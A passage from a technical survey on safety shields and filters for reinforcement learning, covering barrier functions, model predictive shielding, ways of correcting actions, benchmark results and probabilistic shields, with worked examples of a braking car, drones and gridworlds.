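A neural network can represent h here too. According to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025), the main bottleneck is proving that such a network is valid, which gets harder as the network and the number of state variables grow. In continuous time, the condition involves the network's slope as well as its output. Vertovec and colleagues extended bound propagation to cover the slope, and could verify larger networks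 than earlier methods based on exact logical solvers.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. Some traffic networks are monotone, because extra cars on one road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. Monotone systems are much easier to analyse because, for a box of possible states, one only needs to check extreme corners instead of points throughout the box.

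Alavi and colleagues proved the safety of a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. With suitable boxes, the number of simulator queries grows only linearly with the number of variables. These hard guarantees show that a large number of variables does not by itself make a proof impossible. But the theorem also requires that an unsafe state remain unsafe when any of its variables is raised. This condition suits a limit on congestion better than a pillar that a robot can pass on either side.

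### Predictive filters and model predictive shielding

At every step, a predictive safety filter solves an optimisation problem to find a plan that stays safe, reaches the terminal set, and starts with an action as close as possible to the policy's proposal. If the equations of motion are linear and the constraints have flat faces, this problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Nonlinear equations generally make it much harder, because a solver may fail to find a valid plan even when one exists. Such a failure reduces performance, but the stored plan keeps the system safe.

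Bastani's model predictive shielding replaces the optimisation with a simulation:

1. Simulate one step with the learned policy's action.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a fixed backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches an invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, carry out the learned action. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

The time needed at each step grows linearly with N. The system has to start in the invariant set, and from then on the backup policy can always bring it back there.

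The backup policy has two parts. For a walking robot, a recovery policy brings the robot to a stop, and an equilibrium controller then keeps it standing. The recovery policy can be another neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody has to prove that it works, because the safeguard rejects the proposed action if recovery fails in the simulation. A bad recovery policy makes the robot move more slowly or pause more often, but it doesn't make the robot less safe. Without a recovery policy, the robot could never leave its resting positions.

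The equilibrium controller needs a proof. A pole balanced on a cart falls over at the slightest push, so Bastani uses a controller that corrects small deviations, and computes a region around the upright position in which the controller provably succeeds. This calculation requires polynomial equations of motion. For systems whose equations are not polynomial, Bastani uses a polynomial approximation, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

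One simulation is enough because Bastani assumes the equations are known and contain no randomness. If disturbances are possible, the backup policy must succeed under all of them, so the safeguard must compute sets of states instead of a single path.

Schoellig and colleagues compare several of these methods by how much work they require before and during use. The table extends this comparison to all seven methods and includes the limits described by Bastani and by Krasowski and colleagues.

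| Method | Best suited to | Work before use | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from temporal logic | Finite models and rules about sequences of states | Solve a game whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables | Look up the permitted actions |
| Theorem proving | Systems that a compact formula can describe | Find and prove the formula, often by hand | Evaluate the formula |
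| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Few state variables, obstacles of any shape | Fill a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables | Look up V |
| Set-based reachability | Nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances | Design a fallback and a terminal set | Compute reachable sets, usually at polynomial cost |
| Barrier function | Systems whose motion depends linearly on the action | Find and prove a function, possibly at exponential cost | Solve a small one-step problem |
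| Predictive control | Mainly linear systems | Find a small terminal set | Optimise a whole plan |
| Model predictive shielding | Known systems without disturbances | Design a backup policy and prove its final part safe | Simulate up to N steps |

### Why the policy can keep learning

None of these methods needs to analyse the learned policy. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, show this clearly with a combined policy h that consists of a neural network f, a simple fallback g and an invariant set I that g provably never leaves:

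h(s) = f(s) if every possible next state after f(s) lies in I, and g(s) otherwise

Any change that training makes to f leaves the proof intact, because the proof depends only on g, I and the worst-case model. Even a network that always proposed full acceleration would never take the system out of I. The safeguard therefore also works during training, when the policy performs worst. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) likewise keeps the shield outside the learning rule, so engineers can use any learning algorithm.

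A fixed fallback may be too cautious for a policy that has improved a lot. Anderson and colleagues therefore update the fallback too, periodically training a new one to imitate the combined policy. The new fallback has to be piecewise linear, with a linear rule for each region of states, so that a verifier can prove it safe and compute a new invariant set. The neural network never goes through the verifier. On four of ten control tasks, this approach found better policies than a version with a fixed fallback.

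Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that engineers who check actions at run time also don't have to list every traffic situation in advance. But a shield, a Hamilton-Jacobi grid or an invariant set covers only the states that engineers included when they computed it, so it can be just as hard to scale as policy verification. Of the safeguards in this section, only those that plan or simulate from the current state avoid most of this work.

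Even these methods need a model and a terminal set analysed beforehand. That analysis can be the hardest part of building a safeguard, yet research often takes it for granted. Jin and colleagues assume that a suitable fallback controller is available. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that shields usually also require known safety-relevant dynamics, which engineers seldom have in practice.

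## Replacing, projecting or masking actions, and the cost to performance

A safeguard that rejects an action has to supply another one. Any verified action keeps the system safe, but the choice affects how well the system performs its task and what the policy can learn. Krasowski and colleagues sort the options into replacement, projection and masking. In the formulas below, φ(s, a) = 1 again means the safeguard has verified action a in state s, and a* is the action the system carries out.

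Replacement swaps a rejected action for one that may have nothing to do with it:

a* = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

Here ψ(s) is either the fallback controller's action or a random choice among the verified actions. Using the fallback is quicker because the safeguard doesn't have to compute which other actions are safe.

Projection picks the verified action closest to the proposal:

a* = the action â with φ(s, â) = 1 that minimises the distance between a and â

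Projecting an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one usually means solving an optimisation problem, as a predictive safety filter does. Projection also needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the choice is between turning left, picking up the parcel and waiting.

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. For a stochastic policy π with a list of possible actions, the new probabilities are

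π*(a | s) = φ(s, a) × π(a | s) / (the sum of π(a′ | s) over all verified actions a′)

The safeguard has to check every action at every step, which is practical if there are few of them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* masks actions with MaskablePPO, a version of the learning algorithm PPO that accepts a list of permitted actions.

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 10 m/s, 16 metres from an obstacle. If it can brake at 5 m/s², the safeguard lets it coast or brake fully, but not accelerate at 2 m/s². Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.5, coasts with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2. The table shows what the car does under each correction.

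| Correction | Accelerate | Coast | Brake fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Replacement by the fallback | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Only masking preserves the policy's ratio of coasting to braking. The fallback makes the car brake far more often than it would under the policy alone, so the training data contains a lot of braking and little else. Random replacement adds the same probability to every safe action, which widens exploration but makes less use of what the policy has learned.

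### Continuous actions

Now suppose the car can choose any acceleration from −5 to 3 m/s². The verified actions run from −5 to about 0.87. Projection turns every proposal above 0.87 into 0.87, so the agent's experience concentrates at the edge of the safe range. After half a second at 0.87 m/s², the car needs all of its remaining distance to stop, and full braking is the only safe action left. Krasowski and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave very few safe actions. Small numerical errors also made some of their optimisation problems unsolvable, so a projection safeguard also needs a fallback.

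A mask can't list infinitely many actions, but it can rescale the whole range to fit the safe part:

a* = −5 + (a + 5) × 5.87 / 8

A proposal of 2 m/s² becomes 0.14 m/s², and a proposal to coast becomes braking at 1.33 m/s². Rescaling therefore changes proposals that were already safe. In any given state, it always maps the same proposal to the same action, so the policy can learn to compensate. Krasowski and colleagues used a mask of this kind, which requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range. If the safe actions don't form such a box, the safeguard has to use a smaller one that excludes some of them.

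Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed this restriction. Their masks work for convex sets, in which every point on a straight line between two safe actions is also safe. The simplest, the ray mask, draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the distance along it:

a* = c + (distance from c to the edge of the safe set / distance from c to the edge of the full range) × (a − c)

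They tested three masks with PPO on a navigation task, two quadrotor tasks and a simulated walking robot. All three learned faster and reached higher rewards than PPO without a mask. (For the walking robot, the mask enforced a limit on electrical power, not a safety rule.)

### Which action to learn from

After a correction, the learning algorithm can record the action that the policy proposed or the one that the system carried out. Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of record:

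- the proposed action, with the reward that the executed action earned
- the same, minus a penalty for triggering the safeguard
- the executed action, with its reward
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action brings, on the executed action. This seems reasonable because that action caused the result. However, on-policy algorithms such as PPO are based on the assumption that the current policy chose the actions in the training data, and an action substituted by the safeguard violates that assumption. Off-policy algorithms avoid this problem because they can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

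Recording the proposed action causes a different problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. If the car proposes 2 m/s² or 3 m/s², projection produces 0.87 either way, and the reward is the same. An accurate critic therefore rates the two proposals equally, and the policy has no reason to move from 3 towards the safe range. A penalty gives it one. With the common choice

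penalty = w × (a − a*)²

and a weight w of 1, proposing 2 m/s² costs about 1.3 and proposing 3 m/s² costs about 4.5.

### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested all of these methods on their simulated pendulum and quadrotor. They used five algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions. They trained each combination with ten random seeds. Every method checked actions against the same invariant set, so the differences in results come from how each method corrected actions and what it recorded.

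The table gives average results from 30 test episodes on the quadrotor task, where rewards closer to zero are better. It leaves out the violation rates of the safeguarded agents, which were all zero. Except in the last column, the agents learned from their proposed actions without a penalty.

| Algorithm | Violation rate, no safeguard | Reward, no safeguard | Projection | Random replacement | Random replacement with penalty |
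|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| PPO, discrete | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

With DQN, random replacement scored −0.05 and projection −0.09. Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement scored about −0.18 and projection about −0.24. The penalty improved these averages to about −0.16 and −0.21. Replacement also interfered less. With SAC, it changed 5% of the agent's actions, while projection changed 52%.

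Masking was the least predictable method. It scored highest of the three with TD3 (−0.16) but lowest with continuous PPO (−0.43). Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement with a penalty, partly because it is easy to build, and would use projection mainly where engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

PPO's performance also depends heavily on which action is recorded for learning. With discrete actions and random replacement, PPO scored −0.13 when it learned from its own proposed actions, and the safeguard changed 2% of its actions. When it learned from the executed actions, it scored −0.42 and the safeguard changed 82%. TD3 and SAC, which are off-policy, did about equally well with either record. The textbook's advice therefore suits TD3 and SAC much better than PPO.

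This benchmark favors safeguards because the invariant set surrounds the position the quadrotor is supposed to hold. An agent that stays safe is therefore already close to doing its task, and part of the improvement over agents without a safeguard may come from this. The tasks are also small, with two state variables for the pendulum and six for the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues did not test whether the findings carry over to real systems, but they expect them to, because engineers often use simplified models with few variables for safety checks.

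Markgraf and colleagues included tasks in which safety and performance conflict. In one, an agent had to navigate past obstacles by the shortest path, so the best route ran close to them. In another, a controller had to keep a building comfortable while saving electricity. They also tested a pendulum and a quadrotor, and used projection in every task. With A2C, an on-policy algorithm, penalties helped a lot on the pendulum and quadrotor and slightly in the building, but made navigation slightly worse. On the pendulum, too large a penalty could greatly reduce TD3's performance. A penalty is therefore a sensible default, but its weight needs testing on each task.

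Normally the safeguard is part of the environment, and the policy learns its effects from experience. Engineers can instead make projection the last layer of the policy network and compute how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same either way. In practice, the second design suffers more from action aliasing. Slightly reducing a proposal of 3 m/s² doesn't change the executed action, so the computed gradient is zero. In the usual design, errors in the critic can happen to leave a nonzero gradient for the policy to follow.

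TD3 did clearly better with the usual design on three of the four tasks. Once Markgraf and colleagues added terms that penalise the distance to the safe action, at least one version of the built-in projection always matched or beat the usual design. But training took 3 to 12 times as long, and the extra computation seems hard to justify for most purposes.

### When a safeguard costs nothing

A good enough safeguard need not reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect safeguard, which accepts every action from which the system can stay safe forever and corrects all others.

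The environment and the safeguard together form a new environment, which is still an ordinary MDP. An algorithm that can find the best policy in any MDP of this kind can therefore find the best one here. That policy is at least as good as the best safe policy for the original environment, because a perfect safeguard never interferes with a safe policy. It can't be better either, since the system only carries out safe actions, so the two policies earn the same reward.

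The theorem doesn't depend on how the safeguard corrects unsafe actions. The differences in the 2023 benchmark are compatible with it, because those agents trained for at most 200,000 steps and the theorem concerns what they could eventually learn. Oh and colleagues also ran experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Their agents had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as agents without a safeguard.

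Real safeguards are rarely perfect. If the car's safeguard assumes the brakes deliver 4 m/s² when they always deliver 5 m/s², it rejects coasting at 16 metres even though coasting is safe. Training cannot recover the lost time. The theorem's benchmark is the best safe policy, so the car still gives up any time it could save by taking risks.

### A shield that looks ahead

A safeguard can also reduce performance if the environment has changed since training. Jin and colleagues show this in small gridworlds, where an agent moves from cell to cell towards a goal. Their agent uses the Dyna-Q algorithm, which keeps a table of Q-values, or estimates of the future reward for each action in each cell. The algorithm updates the table using both real steps and steps simulated with a learned model.

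In one test, new obstacles block the route the agent learned. Without a safeguard, the agent runs into them. A simple shield replaces each unsafe move with "stop", so the agent stays safe but never reaches its goal. Its Q-values still favour the blocked route, so it keeps proposing the same move and the shield keeps rejecting it.

Jin and colleagues' predictive shield steps in earlier and chooses the substitute more carefully:

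1. Check whether the agent's preferred actions are safe for the next N steps. If they are, let the agent continue.
2. Otherwise, copy the Q-values for all cells within N + 1 steps.
3. Simulate moves in this area, replacing every unsafe one with a safe one, and update the copied values with the results.
4. Take the best action according to the copy, or occasionally a random one, after a final safety check. Then repeat the process from the new cell.

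The agent's original Q-values never change, because an obstacle may be temporary. The random actions help the agent escape if it starts going in circles.

In the other test, a gate that was open during training stays closed until the third time step. The table compares the methods' averages over six starting cells in each world. A path ratio of 1 means the shortest safe route.

| Method | Path ratio, new obstacles | Path ratio, gate | Seconds per step, new obstacles | Seconds per step, gate |
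|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q retrained in the changed world | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| Simple shield | never arrives | 1.000 | never arrives | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.073 | never arrives | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |

With no lookahead (N = 0), the agent got caught in a loop. Looking one step ahead was enough to get past the obstacles. Looking two steps ahead instead of one shortened the path by less than 2% but took 53% more computing time per step.

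The agent with the simple shield did better at the gate because it waited there and went through as soon as the gate opened, while the retrained agent had learned to go around. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this result was partly luck. If the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, the detour would be faster, and an agent with the simple shield would still be waiting at the gate.

The experiment shows that a substitute action can be safe and still make the task impossible, though two tiny worlds are not much evidence. Jin and colleagues claim only that their method finds the best route if nothing moves, the model is complete and N is large enough to cover every cell the agent can reach.

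### Removing the safeguard after training

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found that removing a safeguard after training usually worsened results. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that engineers can remove it once the agent has learned an optimal policy.

A shield that works at run time was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first or make the other one crash. As the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of a collision for each possible turn at the next crossing and blocks turns that are too risky. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it is still much less than the time needed to precompute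 a shield for every situation, which took about six hours for only ten steps in a similar setting.

Könighofer and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-learning, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. They trained some agents without a shield, some with one, and some with an "informed" shield, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 each time it blocked an action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won in the riskiest version of the task, where the reward encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent.

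| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

All the agents played about equally well with a shield, and none lost through a collision. When they played without it, the agents that had trained with a shield won far fewer games and crashed more often than the one that hadn't.

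An agent learns to avoid collisions from the penalties it receives for crashing. Behind a shield, it never crashes and never receives the penalty, so it can value a dangerous turn as highly as a safe one. The informed shields were meant to fix this but only partly succeeded. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that their penalties were harder to learn from because they came at a turn that might lead to a crash several steps later, while an unprotected agent is penalized at the crash itself. Penalties from a strict shield did considerably reduce collisions for a more cautious agent that concentrated on apples.

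Even an optimal policy can be dangerous without its safeguard. Suppose a car's task is to arrive quickly, and projection replaces every unsafe acceleration the policy proposes with the highest safe one. A policy that always proposes 3 m/s² can then be optimal, but without the safeguard it drives into an obstacle. Oh and colleagues' theorem therefore requires the same safeguard in training and in use.

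*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) points out that adding a shield only after training can hurt performance more than training with one from the start, because the policy may have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield keeps interrupting. In Könighofer and colleagues' Snake experiments, the size of this effect depended on the agent. A simpler agent trained without a shield won 54 of 100 games once a shield was added, while the same kind of agent won 96 if it had also trained with the shield. The deep Q-learning agents showed almost no difference.

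Engineers who want both safety and good performance should therefore normally use the same safeguard during and after training. If they remove it after training, they have to verify the policy on its own, even if the safeguard rarely intervened.

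## Safeguards that accept a small probability of failure

A drone in gusty wind may have no risk-free action. A classical shield allows only actions after which the system can certainly stay safe, so in this case it blocks every action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) extends the classical shield to such cases by allowing the actions with the lowest attainable risk. The drone then always has at least one allowed action, but the shield blocks any action even slightly riskier than the safest one.

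Requiring zero risk can reduce reward even where it is possible. Koenighofer and colleagues trained their delivery drone with shields that capped each action's risk over the next 20 steps at 0%, 3% or 5%. The zero-risk shield made the drone fly around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. The other two let it fly between the buildings but kept it slightly further from the walls. With either of these, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

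Engineers may therefore want a shield that accepts some risk but keeps the total below a limit, such as one crash in 100 flights. Building such a shield is much harder than building one that forbids all risk.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed the δ-shield. Let r(s, a) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the system takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. Let r*(s) be the lowest such probability among all the actions in s. The δ-shield allows a if

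δ × r(s, a) ≤ r*(s)

With δ = 1, the safeguard allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, it allows every action that has at most twice the lowest attainable risk. A model checker computes the probabilities in advance and stores them in a table, so engineers can change δ while the system is running.

A δ-shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action, because in some states every action is dangerous. If a robot's safest action carries a 10% risk, a fixed limit of 5% would block every action, but a δ-shield always allows at least the safest one.

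Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots in a simulated warehouse. They estimated the probabilities by observing how the ghosts or other robots moved depending on the agent's position. They left the coins and other rewards out of the safety model, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one. Shielded agents broke the safety rules less often, performed better and needed far fewer training episodes.

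However, the ratio gives odd results at the extremes. If the safest action has no risk, a δ-shield blocks every action with any risk, unless δ is 0. If the safest action has a 50% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows every action. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between the two risks instead of the ratio.

A δ-shield also does not depend on the risk limit that engineers want to enforce. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a state offers one action with a 10% risk and another with a 14% risk. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both, although the riskier one breaks the limit on its own. If the risks are 0% and 10% instead, every policy respects the limit, but the shield still blocks the riskier action. Heck and colleagues prove that both kinds of error can occur for any δ strictly between 0 and 1.

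A shield can instead allow only actions whose risk is below a fixed threshold. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this, but allows the least risky actions if none is below the threshold. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

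In another test, the agent had to reach its goal without being caught by an opponent. The shield assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent, and used a threshold of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while an agent without a shield never learned to avoid it reliably. These results are averages over only five runs in small gridworlds. The toolkit has to list every state of its model, so it can't yet handle large models.

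### How acceptable risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues show this with a three-stage process in which the whole run may fail with probability at most 0.2. At each of the first two stages, the policy can choose a careful action, which always leads to the next stage, or a risky one, which fails with probability 0.1. The last stage offers no choice and also fails with probability 0.1.

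| Stage one | Stage two | Probability of failure during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.1 |
| Risky | Careful | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Careful | Risky | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 |

The policy can take one risky action without exceeding the limit, but not two. At either stage, the risky action raises the least attainable risk from 0.1 to 0.19. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 therefore allows it both times, and so does a shield with a fixed threshold of 0.2 per action. To enforce the limit, a shield needs a record at stage two of what the policy did at stage one.

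Koenighofer and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a policy can take a certain risky action only once without breaking the limit. Their probabilistic shield has no memory and accounts only for the remaining risk. They acknowledge that a policy could then take the risky action at every step and break the limit. But they say a shield with memory would block actions because of risks the system had already survived. They also consider such a shield hard to compute and often too restrictive.

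Whether past risks should count depends on the purpose of the limit. A drone that has survived a risky manoeuvre is no more likely to crash because of it, so only the remaining risk matters for the rest of that flight. But an operator who has promised that at most one flight in 100 will crash has to count the risks on every flight, including flights that went well.

### Why no shield can do everything

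An ideal shield would keep every policy's probability of failure within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some systems have no shield that does both.

The proof uses only five states: a start, "heads", "tails", success and failure. The system first tosses a fair coin. After either result, the policy can choose a safe action, which always succeeds, or a dangerous one, which always fails. If the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5, a safe policy can take the dangerous action on heads or on tails, but not on both.

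Suppose the coin lands on heads and the policy proposes the dangerous action.

- If the shield blocks it, the shield also interferes with a policy that takes the dangerous action only on heads, which is safe.
- If the shield allows it, the shield has to interfere on tails, or a policy that takes the dangerous action on both sides will always fail. But it then also interferes with a policy that takes the dangerous action only on tails, which is safe too.

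The same argument works for stricter limits. If the limit is 1%, the first step can lead to "heads" with probability 1%, to "tails" with probability 1%, and otherwise straight to success. The policy can again take the dangerous action in only one of the two states without exceeding the limit.

A nonzero limit on the probability of failure is hard for a shield to enforce because the shield observes only one run, while the probability depends on all possible runs. If a coin toss decides what happens next and the coin lands on heads, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on tails. With a limit of zero, it doesn't need that information, because a single possible run that ends in failure makes a policy unsafe, whatever the policy does in other runs.

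More memory or computing power would not help, because the theorem covers every shield that decides from the history of the current run and the policy's proposed choice. Engineers could avoid the problem by analysing what the policy would do on all other runs, but that would amount to verifying the policy.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that lacks information about how the policy would have acted on all other runs can make an assumption instead. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible on those runs, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

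The optimistic shield keeps track of the incurred risk, which measures how much riskier the policy's choices have been than the safest ones:

incurred risk = the sum over all steps k so far of P(hₖ) × (r(sₖ, dₖ) − r*(sₖ))

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, P(hₖ) is the probability of that history given the choices made along it, and dₖ is the policy's choice in state sₖ. If the choice is random, r(sₖ, dₖ) is the average risk of the possible actions. The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk, including that choice, is at most the limit minus r*(s₀), the least attainable risk at the start.

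In the three-stage example, the limit is 0.2 and the least attainable risk is 0.1, so the policy has a budget of 0.1. Suppose it chooses between the careful and the risky action at stage one by tossing a fair coin. The risk of this choice is

0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145

The incurred risk is therefore 0.045, and the optimistic shield allows the choice.

The pessimistic shield starts from the most dangerous policy, which fails with probability 0.271. It allows a choice only if the policy's behaviour so far, including that choice, has reduced this figure by at least 0.071, to the limit of 0.2. With the coin toss, the worst case becomes

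0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305

This is a reduction of only 0.0405, so the shield makes the policy take the careful action. The worst case then falls to 0.19, and the policy can take the risky action at stage two.

The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it may interfere with safe ones, as it would if this policy had planned to be careful at stage two. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can miss an unsafe one. Suppose the policy tosses a coin at stage one and always takes the risky action at stage two. The optimistic shield sees one of two histories:

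- Risky action at stage one. The probability of reaching stage two this way is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the second choice adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405. The total is 0.0855.
- Careful action at stage one. The probability of reaching stage two this way is 0.5, so the second choice adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. The total is 0.09.

Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. But the policy fails with probability 0.2305, because it takes the extra risk at stage two on both histories and the shield only ever counts one of them.

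Both shields take little computation at run time because they only update a running total. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, however, the pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same actions as the classical one, and the optimistic shield blocked very little.

### Building a shield from past runs

In the coin-toss example, the pessimistic shield blocks the dangerous action on both sides, although allowing it on one side would be safe. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it makes every policy safe and allowing anything more would make some policy unsafe. The coin toss has infinitely many saturated shields. One allows the dangerous action only on heads, another only on tails, and others allow it with probability up to p on heads and up to 1 − p on tails.

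Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every finite MDP and every limit, but the proof does not provide a general way to find one. It also can't determine which saturated shield is best, because that depends on the policies that engineers want to use. They therefore build shields from records of a policy's past choices:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
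2. Take a recorded choice, together with the history that led to it, and add it to what the shield allows.
3. Compute the highest probability of failure among all policies that the new shield would allow. If it is above the limit, remove the choice again.
4. Repeat with the next recorded choice.

The shield gradually approaches a saturated shield and is safe after every round, so engineers can stop at any time. The order of the records affects which actions the shield allows. In the coin-toss example, if the dangerous action on heads comes first, the shield accepts it and later rejects the dangerous action on tails.

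This offline method needs records collected before the shield is in use. An online version starts without records and updates the shield after each run. It blocks a risky choice the first time the policy proposes it, but may allow it from the next run onwards.

Updating the shield in the middle of a run would break the guarantee. Once the coin landed, the shield would start allowing the dangerous action for that outcome, because it had not yet allowed anything dangerous for the other. A policy that always took the dangerous action would then fail every time, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

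### How much the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to avoid a pit in a slippery corridor. In another, a power manager had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. The other two were drone deliveries, one on a small map and one on a large map. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states, and each run lasted 50 steps.

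The table shows results for a greedy policy, which ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2. The "allowed" columns give the share of the policy's choices that each shield left unchanged. The δ-shield is the additive version. The classical shield always kept the probability of failure at zero, which was possible in all four tasks.

| Task | Failure, no shield | Failure, δ-shield | Failure, offline shield | Allowed, classical shield | Allowed, δ-shield | Allowed, offline shield |
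|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2% | 74% | 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.097 | 77% | 100% | 91% |
| Drone, small map | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 21% | 100% | 66% |
| Drone, large map | 0.912 | 0.139 | 0.200 | 16% | 92% | 74% |

In the power-management task, the δ-shield blocked almost nothing, so the policy still failed with probability 0.479, even when the limit was 0.05 or 0.01. On the large map, the δ-shield had a lower risk than the offline shield and blocked fewer actions. But engineers can't rely on this, because nothing ties the δ-shield's behaviour to the limit. The original δ-shield, which uses the ratio, was no better than the classical shield on any task, because the least attainable risk was zero.

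The offline shield's advantage over the classical shield mostly disappeared when the limit was strict. With a limit of 0.01, the offline shield allowed 22% of the greedy policy's choices on the small drone map, compared with 21% for the classical shield. On the large map, both allowed 16%. The better results in the table come from a limit of one failure in five runs, which would be far too high for a real drone.

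A policy that had learned to prefer safe choices benefited more. On the small drone map, it failed with probability 0.014 without a shield. With a limit of 0.01, the offline shield allowed 83% of the policy's choices, while the classical shield allowed 55%. But even with a limit of 0.2, which the policy easily met without a shield, the offline shield blocked about 15% of its choices.

Remembering the whole history makes the shield more permissive, but the shield learns nothing about histories it has not seen. Heck and colleagues tested a version that considers only the current state. On the small drone map with a limit of 0.2, it allowed 24% of the greedy policy's choices, compared with 66% for the offline shield. With a random policy, it allowed 81%, compared with 72% for the offline shield. This is probably because random policies seldom repeat a long history exactly, so the offline shield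 could make little use of its records.

All the shields were fast enough for many control tasks. On one processor core, with simulation time included, the classical shield checked 2,200 to 2,900 choices per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The braking car in the earlier examples makes only 20 decisions per second. The online shield slows down as runs get longer. On the small drone map, it checked 2,200 choices per second in 10-step runs but only 300 in 200-step runs.

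The offline shields used records of a million steps, although most were close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000. Collecting such records is easy in a simulator but could take a long time with a real drone. None of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

### Making the policy declare its risks

The impossibility theorem assumes that the shield knows nothing about what the policy would do on other runs. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by making the policy declare how it will divide up its risk. The system carries a safety level, which is the highest probability of failure still allowed from the current state. Along with each action, the policy has to name a new level for every state that might come next. The shield checks two conditions:

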